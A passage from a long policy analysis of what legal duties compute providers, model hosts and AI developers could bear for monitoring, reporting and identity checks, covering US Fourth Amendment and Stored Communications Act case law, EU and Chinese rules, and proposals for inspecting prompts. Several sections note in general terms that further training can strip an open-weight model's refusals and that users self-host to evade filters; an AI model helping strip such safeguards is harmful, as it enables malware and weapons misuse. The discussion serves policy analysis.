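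Supporters of compulsory scanning could rely on *Skinner* to defend a rule that required hosts to block answers about biological weapons but send nothing to the police, because its purpose would be safety. If alerts went to investigators, the rule would look more like the practice the Court rejected in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police. Both cases concern physical tests, and it is uncertain how courts would apply them to prompts.

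Foreign customers have much less protection. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Congress relied on similar reasoning in 2008 when it let intelligence agencies obtain foreigners' communications from US providers without individual warrants. A duty to inspect only the accounts of foreigners abroad would therefore be easier to defend, but the provider would first need identity checks to find those accounts.

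### A duty to report and a duty to search

Section 2258A of Title 18 of the US Code requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they actually know about it. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. The largest services can be fined up to $850,000 for a first wilful failure to report. But the law explicitly does not require providers to monitor customers or scan for such material, so a company that never looks, and therefore has nothing to report, does not violate it.

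This distinction decided part of *United States v. Miller* (2020). Google's software compared the hashes of a user's email attachments with those of known abuse images and found two matches. The user argued that the reporting law made Google a government agent. The Sixth Circuit disagreed because the law required Google to report what it found but not to compare the hashes. Several other appeals courts have reached the same conclusion.

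A similar AI law could require a host to report a customer it knew to be planning a cyberattack. A law that required the host to examine every prompt for signs of such a plan would be much harder to defend in court. Lu thinks the 2024 proposed rule for cloud providers would not have turned them into government agents, because it required them to report training runs they knew about but did not require scanning. But the rule also covered runs that a provider had "reason to know" about, so a cautious provider might have started looking for them to avoid a fine.

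A company can avoid a reporting duty by not looking for anything to report. A host that finds reports expensive or embarrassing could switch off its classifiers. Lawmakers could discourage this without ordering a search, for example by requiring hosts to publish whether they scan and how many reports they make.

### What the police can open after an alert

Under the private search doctrine, when a company has searched on its own initiative, the police may repeat the search without a warrant but may not go beyond it. The doctrine is easy to apply when the police open a file that an employee has already opened, but harder to apply when only software has examined the file.

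In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the email and all four images to NCMEC, where an analyst opened them. The Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a government body or at least a government agent, and that the analyst had searched more than AOL had, because nobody at AOL had opened the email or looked at the other three images.

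In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched all four images that the police later viewed. The Ninth Circuit still found the police search unlawful, because no Google employee had looked at the user's files. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit had allowed a detective to open similar files, reasoning that hash matching was so reliable that the detective learned nothing new. The Fifth Circuit has taken a similar view. Because the circuits disagree, the police may need a warrant in California for a file they could open without one in Ohio.

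An alert about a prompt would be a problem even under the Sixth Circuit's approach, because a text classifier only estimates whether a prompt is harmful, whereas a hash match shows that a file is almost certainly identical to a known image. In the earlier example of a host with 100 million requests a day, only about one alert in 1,050 concerned a harmful request. An officer who opened Brackwater's flagged prompts would learn a great deal that nobody at the host had known.

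The officer could ask a judge for a warrant, which requires a "fair probability" of finding evidence. Courts avoid putting a number on this, but one chance in 1,050 is plainly too low, and one in 13, the chance after a second model's review, might also be too low. The host could improve the officer's chances of getting a warrant by having an employee read the prompt first.

The law therefore gives hosts that want to help the police a reason to let employees read more of their customers' text. Lu describes this as difficult for compute providers, because they would have to review flagged cases closely enough to support a report, but do so for their own business reasons. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reports only the type and severity of a risk, protects customers better but gives the police much less information.

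### Usage records and the third-party doctrine

The government conducts a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to cheques and deposit slips in 1976, in an unrelated case also called *United States v. Miller*, and to dialled telephone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979.

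The doctrine helps explain why the government can require banks to report so much about their customers without a warrant. Lu expects it to cover a compute provider's purchase and usage records too, because the provider keeps them for routine business. Several appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their internet addresses.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required a warrant for seven days of records showing where a suspect's phone had been. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided after Lu's article, it extended this protection to two hours of location data. Police investigating a robbery had obtained a warrant requiring Google to identify phones within 150 metres of a credit union. The Court held that obtaining the data was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether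 the warrant was valid.

The majority declined to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal a great deal about a person's life, and because people don't really choose to share them when sharing is part of using a phone. The majority also compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. This comparison should help anyone who claims privacy in prompts and uploaded files, although the case did not involve either.

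The implications of *Chatrie* for usage data are less clear. A monthly total of chip-hours resembles a bank record, since the provider needs it to send a bill. A time-stamped log of every request shows a person's habits, so it is more like Google's location history, which recorded a phone's position about 720 times a day.

Courts would also have to decide whether AI services are as unavoidable as phones. Talking to a chatbot on a phone is close to the situation the Court had in mind. Brackwater, which rents sixteen chips under a commercial contract, would have more trouble arguing that it had no real choice. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* treats police access to chatbot histories as an emerging legal issue.

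The justices disagreed about how to reach the result. Justice Gorsuch, who had written the *Ackerman* opinion as an appeals judge, would have ruled for Chatrie because the location data "qualifies as his personal property", CyberScoop reported. That approach would protect Brackwater's source code well but give little protection to billing records that belong to the provider. Justice Alito, in dissent, warned that the decision would send "seismic waves" through the law.

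The case also shows how quickly demands for a large store of data can grow. Google received 982 warrants in 2018 seeking to identify phones that had been near crime scenes, and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved location histories onto users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

A law requiring hosts to keep every prompt for 30 days would create a similar store. The police could ask for a list of everyone who had written about a particular hospital's software, which would include Brackwater.

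### Encryption and consent

Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data have a particularly strong claim to privacy because they have deliberately tried to keep others out. One federal court has compared encrypted files to objects in an opaque container, which the police usually need a warrant to open. The Supreme Court has not decided whether encryption creates a reasonable expectation of privacy.

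The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encrypting a message can't create a reasonable expectation of privacy under the Fourth Amendment. He compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language. In his view, the Fourth Amendment limits how the government obtains a message, but if the government already has it lawfully, it is free to work out what the message means.

Critics reply that encryption is a lock, because an investigator can learn a language or guess a simple code, but nobody can realistically guess a modern encryption key. They add that some of the cases Kerr relied on had other explanations, such as the owner having thrown the papers away.

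The disagreement probably matters less than it seems. Even on Kerr's view, the police need a lawful way to obtain Brackwater's files, and after *Chatrie* a court may well require a warrant for files in an online account whether or not they are encrypted. The two views would lead to different results mainly when the government already lawfully held an encrypted copy and wanted to decrypt it, because Kerr would not treat the decryption as a new search.

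The government could also argue that customers agreed to a search in the terms of service, but courts are divided on this argument. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a court held that a user had consented to Microsoft's scanning of stored files by accepting its terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that customers still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms allowed it to access them. Another court considered how clearly the terms warned customers that the company would help the police.

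Lu doubts that the large compute providers' terms amount to consent, because the providers describe customers as controlling their own data. The terms for the strongest AI models are more explicit about storage and human review, so a court might more easily find consent there. But Congress could not easily avoid the Fourth Amendment by requiring every host to insert a consent clause, because consent must be voluntary and customers would have no other host to choose. Kerr argued in a 2024 article that terms of service should be irrelevant to consent.

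### The Stored Communications Act

Congress added separate protections in the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which sets different requirements for different types of information held by online services.

| What investigators want | What they usually need | Example from Brackwater's account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, sign-in times and internet addresses | A subpoena, which often doesn't require a judge's approval | The founder's name and bank card |
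| Other records about the customer | A court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an investigation | A detailed log of its requests |
| Content | A warrant | The source code in its prompts |

The Act's text lets investigators get some content without a warrant, including emails more than 180 days old. In *Warshak*, however, the Sixth Circuit held that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails, and federal prosecutors have generally followed that rule elsewhere. A know-your-customer rule would make providers collect almost the same information that is available by subpoena, so it would considerably increase what investigators can learn without going to a judge.

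The Act also limits what providers may disclose voluntarily. Generally, a provider that serves the public can't disclose a customer's content to anyone, though exceptions include consent, reports to NCMEC and emergencies that threaten someone's life. It can share account records with other companies more freely, so hosts can warn each other about a suspicious payment card more easily than they can exchange the customer's prompts.

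The 1986 Act seems to fit AI services well. It covers companies that offer "computer storage or processing services" and protects both what customers send and what processing creates from it, which could include prompts and outputs.

But the Act protects content held by a processing service only if the provider is not allowed to access it for purposes other than storage or processing. A customer whose contract lets the host use prompts to train new models could lose this protection. It is less clear whether abuse monitoring has the same effect, since the host could describe it as part of running the service. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that the Act covers prompts and outputs even when a host checks them for misuse.

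The Act contains no general duty to retain data. Investigators can ask a provider to preserve existing records about a particular account for 90 days, and can renew the request once. A requirement to store every customer's prompts would be much broader.

### Reports, opinions and decryption tools

The First Amendment protects people and companies from some laws that force them to speak. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Zauderer* (1985), the government can require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is justified and not too burdensome. Lu expects that a duty to report a customer's name, payment details or computing use would pass this test, because providers already collect this information and little of it is open to dispute.

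A duty to report what a model might be used for is more vulnerable to legal challenge. The provider would have to decide what the customer intended, which uses counted as malicious and whether the model was good enough to help with them. Lu argues that such judgements may not be "purely factual", in which case the government would need a much stronger justification.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a later dispute over social media, supports this argument. The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made large platforms report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court found that the reports would probably force the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A host required to say whether Brackwater was acting "maliciously" could make a similar complaint, but its complaint would be weaker if the law required only the number of accounts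 the host had suspended.

In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone that a mass shooter had used. Apple objected that writing software to defeat its own security would be compelled speech. The FBI then got into the phone by another method, so the courts never settled whether orders to write decryption software compel speech.

Lu thinks an order to build a backdoor into a cloud service would probably be unconstitutional. Courts have recognised some computer code as speech, and encryption reflects a provider's public promises about privacy. The government would therefore have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. That would be difficult because a backdoor would expose every customer in order to reach a few suspects, who could avoid it by encrypting their data themselves.

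The argument's weak point is its claim that decryption software expresses an idea. The main cases on encryption code involved academics who wanted to share it. A tool that Microsoft wrote and nobody outside the company ever read would be quite different. Federal law has also required telephone companies since 1994 to build networks that the police can wiretap.

Congress left "information services" out of the 1994 Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and generally excused telephone companies from decrypting what their customers had encrypted. Congress can therefore protect encryption by statute, but these exceptions are not evidence that the First Amendment requires it to. The Fourth Amendment seems to offer a stronger argument against a mandatory backdoor, because it protects the customer's files whether or not code counts as speech.

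### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act explicitly bars authorities from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries, which include hosting companies, to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. US law has no direct equivalent.

The ban dates from 2000, and the EU's Court of Justice has explained how far it goes. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the court refused a Belgian music royalties society's request to make a social network filter everything its users stored, permanently and at the network's expense. In a 2019 case involving Facebook, it allowed a national court to order the removal of posts identical or equivalent to one already found defamatory.

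European courts can order a company to look for specified material, but not to search generally for illegal material. A court could probably order a company to block copies of one stolen file, but not to check every customer's files for signs of hacking.

The Digital Services Act also encourages hosting companies to act on complaints. They are not liable for illegal material that customers store unless they know about it and fail to act quickly. Anyone can send a notice identifying the material and explaining why it is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could see from it, without a detailed legal analysis, that the material was illegal. Companies don't lose this protection merely because they search voluntarily and in good faith.

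Like Section 2258A, the duty to tell the authorities about threats to life, described earlier in connection with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, depends on information the company already has. It covers many more crimes than Section 2258A does.

A compute provider that stores Brackwater's files is a hosting company under the Act. Model hosts are harder to classify, because the Act defines hosting as storing, at a user's request, information the user provided. Saved conversations and uploaded documents may fit this definition. The model's answers fit it less well, and a service that answers a request and keeps no copy hardly fits it. Abuse-monitoring logs are also hard to fit under the definition, because the host stores them for its own purposes.

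A chatbot's search feature could fall under the Act's rules for search engines. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, above the 45 million at which the Act's strictest duties can apply. But treating that feature as a search engine would not help to classify an API that a company such as Brackwater uses to analyse code.

A model host outside the Act would avoid the Act's duties to report threats and explain suspensions, but it would also lose the protection of Article 8. A government could then order it to scan every prompt without breaking Article 8's ban on general monitoring. Civil-liberties groups that want to limit inspection therefore have a reason to argue that the Act should cover model hosts.

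The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would still apply to such an order. In 2014 the Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years, even though the records did not include content. In 2020 it allowed laws requiring providers to keep the identities of all their users, but continued to restrict general retention of communications data. If the court took the same approach to AI companies, identity records would be easy to justify, but detailed usage logs might have more protection than they do in the United States.

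Europe also has a clearer ruling on decryption. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia violated the right to privacy by demanding that Telegram help decrypt certain users' messages, partly because complying would have weakened encryption for every user. The court is separate from the EU, but all EU countries must follow the human rights convention it interprets.

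### Where the AI Act places duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties mainly to developers and professional users of AI. Renting out chips does not in itself create any duty under the Act. A developer of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce the danger of misuse, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

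The Act does not require developers to read prompts, but the official code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists monitoring and filtering a model's inputs and outputs among the possible safeguards. A developer may therefore choose inspection as the easiest way to reduce a risk. The Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability rules and monitoring ban in place.

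This arrangement gets complicated when a company other than the developer runs the model. If a customer misuses Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic has the developer's duties, but AWS holds the prompts. Anthropic would need a contract requiring AWS to share enough information about serious incidents. A count of flagged accounts might be enough for general monitoring, but an investigation would probably need more detail.

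The Act does require logs to be kept for some AI uses that it classes as high-risk, under rules that start later than those for general-purpose models. If a hospital uses AI to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital, rather than the company that supplies its chips, would have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Depending on the system, the logs could contain sensitive information about patients.

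### Scanning for child-abuse material in Europe

EU privacy rules normally prevent messaging companies from examining private messages, and the EU has argued for years about whether to make an exception for detecting child sexual abuse material. A temporary law let companies search for this material voluntarily, but it expired on 3 April 2026. Talks on extending it had broken down in March (Agence Europe, *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail*, 2026).

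The EU restored the exemption in July, and it now lasts until 3 April 2028. According to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*, the new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the participants can read. The law permits scanning but does not require it. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, lists Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo as the companies that scan.

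Negotiations on a permanent law are due to finish on 8 December 2026, but EU governments and the European Parliament still disagree widely. At least nine governments want to let companies search voluntarily for known images, new images and attempts to groom children, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament wants searches to cover only known material, target specific users and be approved in advance, and it is willing to make such searches compulsory.

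Encryption is also in dispute again. In June, leaked documents showed a provisional agreement to exclude encrypted messages. Reuter reports that Ireland, which leads the talks for the governments, has since proposed removing the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association fears that this would allow client-side scanning, in which software checks a message on the user's device before encrypting it.

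The association's president, Stefan von Raumer, also rejects the idea that mass scanning is acceptable because companies do it voluntarily. In American courts, by contrast, a search falls outside the Fourth Amendment because the company freely chose to scan. Supporters of broad scanning answer that targeted orders come too late to find unknown victims. The Commission's representative in the talks said that legal uncertainty already discourages some companies from searching on a large scale.

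The temporary law probably doesn't cover conversations with AI, because the Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) limits it to "interpersonal communications services", meaning exchanges between people. A model host that scans prompts therefore has to justify the scanning mainly under the EU's general data protection law. According to the Council of the EU, the draft permanent law would also cover hosting services, so its effect on AI companies could again depend on whether they count as hosts.

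### China's combined duties

China's rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023, require services that generate text, images or sound to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity number. They also require companies to review what users enter and what the system produces, with software or by hand.

The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies responsible for the content their services generate. A company that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model and notify the authorities. If it finds a customer using the service illegally, it must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and report the matter. A 2024 technical standard calls for a blocklist of at least 10,000 keywords.

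The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public. They include some privacy rules, such as a ban on collecting unnecessary personal information, but these rules don't prevent companies from making the required reports to the authorities. China's Counter-Terrorism Law also requires internet companies to help the authorities with decryption.

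The duties to verify users' identities and review their content have a greater effect together than either would alone. A provider that finds a forbidden question can trace it to a verified name, and Chinese law forbids much political speech as well as fraud and violence. A user who wants to ask about a banned subject can't rely on an anonymous account and may decide not to ask.

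## Which provider should carry which duty

China makes the same companies verify users' identities and review what users write. Lawmakers elsewhere could divide these duties among compute providers, model hosts, developers and customers. The four main proposals for doing so come from companies, researchers and campaign groups, and differ mostly on who should have to look at a customer's work.

### Keeping infrastructure companies out of content

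More than 50 human-rights and digital-rights groups, including EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union and Access Now, argue in Protect the Stack's *Why Infrastructure Providers Should Not Police Content* that companies supplying the internet's basic services should almost never police content. They oppose both voluntary policing and legal requirements to police. The groups were writing about online speech rather than AI, but much of their reasoning also applies to companies that rent out chips.

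They object that infrastructure companies can't act precisely. Twitter can remove a single post, but AWS can only cut off a whole site or account. If a compute provider suspected one of Brackwater's jobs, it might have to stop the company's work for every client. Those clients would have trouble appealing, since they have no contract with the provider. Governments may also try to exploit any system for removing content. Cloudflare reported that after it stopped protecting a neo-Nazi site, authoritarian governments asked it much more often to drop human-rights groups.

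The case is weaker for model hosts. EFF has acknowledged that what counts as infrastructure changes over time, and that a company shouldn't claim to be infrastructure if it isn't crucial to keeping a site online. A compute provider that runs a hospital's website would meet this test, but a model host usually wouldn't, because a customer who loses access to one chatbot can try another. A model host also generates the answer itself, whereas a web host only stores what somebody else wrote.

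Many infrastructure companies oppose broad identity checks too. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) represents data centres, web hosts and domain name companies, most of them small or medium-sized. In its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), it asked the US Commerce Department to withdraw its draft identity rule. The coalition argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so everyone would in effect need "a license to use the Internet". It also cited a presidential advisory committee that concluded in 2023 that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) urged the department to consider the same committee's findings.

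The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* adds that large stores of customer data attract government demands and hackers.

CCIA, a trade association whose members include major American cloud companies, would rather have providers look for signs of attack. Its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) recommended making abuse-detection programmes the main approach, rather than grounds for an exemption from identity checks. Its examples are complaint-handling procedures and "blackbox monitoring", which means observing a system from outside. Such a programme could protect privacy better than collecting identity documents, but only if the provider doesn't read customers' data to find abuse.

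### Limiting compute providers to identity and usage

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers verify their customers and check usage records without reading content. BSA, a software trade group whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, supports a narrower version in which know-your-customer rules concentrate on the most capable models, and suggests a threshold of 10^26 operations (BSA, 2024).

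BSA would make the customer, rather than the cloud provider, report a large training run to the US government. The provider would only check that the customer had reported it, and would not have to ask a French AI lab, for example, how it trains its models or protects their weights. Many providers couldn't answer such questions themselves, because their contracts and technical designs limit their access to customers' data.

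The threshold would still include some large jobs unrelated to AI and miss small but powerful models. BSA acknowledges both problems, and in 2024 it thought providers had no technical means of telling what large amounts of computing were for. Researchers have since become much better at recognising training from power readings and chip counters, so a provider could now question a customer whose usage didn't match its declaration.

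*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter duties. Large providers would have to refuse unverified customers above a computing threshold, log all use under each customer's name and report suspicious activity. The logging would be hard to justify for ordinary accounts, because a provider can enforce a limit on chip-hours with a running total and doesn't need to record when Brackwater's staff work.

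### Asking model hosts to inspect content

Supporters of having model hosts inspect content point out that the host already receives readable prompts and can block an answer before anyone uses it. Microsoft argues that each kind of company sees different risks and controls different safeguards, so safety can't depend on developers alone. Its December proposal would require cloud companies to identify the customers who use AI models and look for signs of serious misuse, as Giella (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*.

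*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a more selective form of inspection. Software would monitor some customers' use of hosted models and keep logs only when a very precise classifier detected a particular danger, such as work on a pathogen. The host could also wait for a second signal, opening the relevant logs if a customer's prompts looked dangerous and its computing use suddenly increased, unless the activity fitted a verified customer's known work.

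This would spare Brackwater but miss many attackers. A person who asks one question about a pathogen causes no jump in computing, and even misuse that involves heavy computing may not always stand out, according to the paper.

Hosts could also put the most dangerous abilities behind a separate service. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* outlines one for advanced biology. Users would have to submit identification such as a passport, which would make it harder to open several accounts and easier to prosecute a terrorist. Access might cost five times as much, to discourage unnecessary use and pay for the safeguards, and the model would still refuse questions about bioterrorism. Patients and students using the ordinary service would not have to show identification. However, it would be difficult to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the ordinary model.

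None of these proposals would have employees read every prompt, but a law requiring hosts to screen text with software would still impose a content-level obligation.

### Putting new duties on developers or wrongdoers

Developers can test a model before anyone uses it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whether or not they publish the weights. It treats publishing as a business decision that shouldn't release a company from its responsibilities.

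The EU's AI Act already takes a similar approach. Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider* explains that the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. The German cloud company IONOS, which hosts open-weight models, tells customers in its document *EU AI Act* that the models' developers are the providers, while IONOS and the customer have separate roles. So a host doesn't take over the developer's duties just by running the model.

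Developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that they can't recall a released model, and that users can get around its safeguards or train them away. It also finds no common standard for deciding when an advanced model is safe to publish. A duty on the developer therefore has to work mainly before release, when nobody knows every way people will use the model. Such a duty also does little about a Chinese model that Americans have already downloaded.

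Companies are divided over how far such duties should go. *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft wants compulsory government tests for the most advanced models but would exempt open-weight models, to spare smaller developers rules they can't meet. In July, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and more than twenty other companies had urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026). CyberScoop noted that the Trump administration was reportedly considering limits on American access to Chinese open-weight models. Exempting all open-weight models from testing seems too broad, because a test that applied only above a high level of capability would already spare most small developers.

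Lawmakers could instead focus on punishing people who misuse AI. This would burden honest customers least, but police and courts need evidence. Microsoft was able to sue the Storm-2139 group because the company had records of the requests. Prosecution works better if somebody has kept reliable account records, so it can't fully replace duties on providers.

### Open-weight models on rented chips

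The hardest case for all these proposals is a customer who installs an open-weight model on rented chips. The developer never receives the prompts, and the compute provider normally can't read them. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* notes that a company that offers a model through an API can monitor use, limit misuse and withdraw access, but loses these powers once the weights are public.

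A company that hosts an open-weight model and sells answers through an API, by contrast, receives readable text, just as Anthropic does when it runs Claude. Its filter may also be the last safeguard. Ansari finds that further training can remove a model's built-in protections but can leave the surrounding platform's controls intact. If a customer uploads a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refuses requests for malware, the host can still check the prompts and outputs.

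It would be odd to excuse the host of an open-weight model merely because somebody else developed the model. But requiring hosts to monitor as much as closed-model developers do could go too far, because those developers don't monitor all their models equally. Anthropic requires 30-day storage only for its strongest models. If every open-weight host had to store all traffic, customers of a fairly weak open model would have less privacy than customers of a stronger closed one. Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the duty on what the model can do.

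Strict filters also make some defensive work harder. After a breach of its systems, Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models, had to stop reading the logs with commercial APIs. Such logs contain the attacker's commands, which a filter can easily misclassify as an attack in progress. Brackwater also needs a model that will discuss malicious code.

A small host's inspection costs depend heavily on how good its classifier is. Suppose the host receives one million requests a day and uses the two-stage review described earlier. At the 4 percent false-alarm rate that Llama Guard 3 had on test prompts, about 400 false alerts a day would reach a person, who would need more than 13 hours to review them. At a 0.1 percent rate, only about 10 would reach a person, who could review them in 20 minutes. A good shared classifier could therefore save a small host most of the expense.

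Small hosts may also be worse at protecting stored prompts. A sensible duty might require them to block requests in a few very dangerous areas, such as biological weapons, without keeping everyone's text for 30 days. They would lose evidence of slow attacks spread over many requests, but they would not create an archive they couldn't protect.

Stricter rules for hosts would also encourage self-hosting. gpt-oss-120b can run on one large data-centre chip, which would cost $72 a day to rent at $3 an hour. Brackwater might self-host to protect its clients' code, and a hacker might do so to avoid the filter. Self-hosting takes some technical skill, so inspection would still stop careless or inexperienced users.

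Lawmakers could try to prevent the move by requiring compute providers to inspect rented machines. Providers would have to keep a way into customers' systems or allow only approved software. Confidential computing, which many banks and hospitals use to protect records, would become difficult or illegal. The hacker could still buy a computer, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud billing records don't cover machines on a company's own premises.

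*Position* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with enforcing a tax on AI use partly through compute providers, since a company could avoid the tax by running an open model itself. The paper recommends research on hardware-level monitoring and cites a proposal for an international registry of advanced chips. Such a registry might identify a company with 5,000 chips but would do little to find someone with only one.

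Some protection therefore has to come from outside the AI industry. A company that makes DNA to order can check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous virus, whichever AI model helped design it. *Comprehensive AI governance* notes that US policy already calls for federally funded researchers to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. The equivalent for cyberattacks is fixing flaws in a hospital's software before hackers find them.

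### Four cases compared

The table applies the possible duties to four kinds of misuse.

| Case | What could detect it | Who could act | What innocent users would give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A restricted company trains a large model | Ownership checks, chip counts and usage records | The compute provider, the chip supplier and export officials | Large customers disclose their owners and usage; small customers disclose very little |
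| An intruder uses a stolen account | Unusual sign-ins or sudden changes in usage; sometimes content | The provider, by cancelling the stolen key and warning the owner | Some records of where they sign in and how much they use |
| A verified customer seeks help with a cyberattack | Content inspection by a model host; on rented chips, usually only a complaint | The model host, and police with the customer's identity | Software examines their prompts, and employees may read some |
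| Someone generates illegal images on rented chips | Complaints, police work, or checks by sites where the images appear | The compute provider, by closing the account; police | Little, if providers respond to complaints; private computing, if they must inspect |

Reading content would add little to an ownership check in the case of the restricted company. A convincing shell company might deceive the provider, but its training code wouldn't reveal the real owner either. Investigators would do better to examine company records and trace payments.

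The main weakness of identity checks is that they don't stop attackers from using stolen accounts. CCIA pointed out that attackers can use compromised passwords or somebody else's identity, and quoted the presidential committee's warning that identity rules could enlarge the market for both. The verified name on a stolen account would also lead the police to the victim. Stolen accounts are much less of a problem for usage monitoring, which can reveal a sudden change in how someone uses the account.

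Some attackers don't need a cloud account. CCIA cited Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China that took over other people's routers and other devices. Identity checks and monitoring by cloud companies would have done little to protect the owners of those devices.

The strongest case for having model hosts inspect content is a verified customer who is planning an attack, because the host can refuse a request to break into a particular hospital. If the customer rents chips instead, the provider may be unable to act until the hospital notices the attack and traces its source.

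A compute provider has the least evidence of misuse when a customer makes illegal images on rented chips, because this may take no more computing than making advertisements. The provider can still respond to a credible complaint, preserve records for the police and make any report the law requires.

Model marketplaces may be better placed to help than cloud providers. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models and training data. These models can contain content and also serve as open-ended tools. A marketplace could remove a model adapted specifically to produce illegal images, without looking inside any renter's machine. Deciding whether to remove a general image model with many lawful uses would be much harder.

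### Audits and penalties

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that regulators inspect providers' identity records, usage logs and system settings. An inspector could check a sample to see whether a provider had verified its customers and followed up on warnings. Audits of model hosts would also need to check real alerts, because a host can follow every written procedure and still use a poor classifier.

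The regulator would need enough staff to inspect providers. BIS estimated that the draft US rule on identity checks could have covered up to 1,837 providers and resellers. Spending one working day on each would occupy about eight people for a year. The regulator would do better to inspect the largest providers regularly and select smaller ones by risk or at random.

The draft relied partly on annual certificates. BSA wanted providers to update the department only after a significant change, because most certificates would contain little new information and officials would have to read them all. That would save work, but a provider that slowly stopped following its procedures would have no formal change to report. Random inspections would catch this better than either annual certificates or updates.

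BSA also asked to shorten the time for keeping customer records after an account closes from two years to a maximum of 90 days. This would reduce the harm from a leak, but serious investigations often take longer. Microsoft took about five months to sue over its stolen keys. By then, a provider following a 90-day limit could have deleted the attacker's records, unless someone had asked it to preserve them. A period of six months to a year might be a reasonable compromise.

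The draft included prison terms and criminal fines of up to $1 million. BSA called criminal penalties disproportionate and thought the civil fines were enough. The Global Network Initiative worried that senior managers could become personally liable for failures. Criminal penalties seem justified for a manager who knowingly helps a banned customer, but they would be harsh for an honest mistake.

The grounds for fines also matter. Fining a provider whenever a customer turns out to be a criminal would encourage the de-risking seen in banking. If regulators fine providers only for skipping checks or ignoring warnings, a provider that does neither can accept Brackwater without risking a fine.

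### Protection for providers that comply

Providers want to know in advance what will protect them from penalties. The i2Coalition asked for clear safe harbours, meaning steps a provider could take to be sure it had complied. It also wanted providers to be allowed to rely on what customers say about their own AI models. Relying on a customer's statement seems fair when the provider can't check it, but not when the provider's own records contradict it.

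BSA suggested exempting companies that meet recognised standards, such as ISO cybersecurity standards. CCIA objected that the draft set no deadline for deciding on exemptions and allowed the department to withdraw one at any time without notice or appeal. A company would hesitate to spend millions on abuse detection if it might lose its exemption and have to build an identity system the following month. Deadlines, written reasons and a right of appeal would solve most of this problem.

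A certificate can show that a company has good security procedures, but not that it responds well when someone reports an attack. *Comprehensive AI governance* warns that rules aimed at a company's internal organisation can turn into box-ticking. A safe harbour could also require evidence of results, such as how quickly the provider cancels stolen keys. It should not cover a provider that knew about an attack and did nothing.

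The law may also have to protect providers from conflicting duties. BSA argued that the reports on AI training required by the draft would break the Stored Communications Act, because providers would give the government customer records without the legal process the Act requires. A regulation can't simply override an act of Congress. BSA's plan to have customers report their own training runs would avoid much of the conflict.

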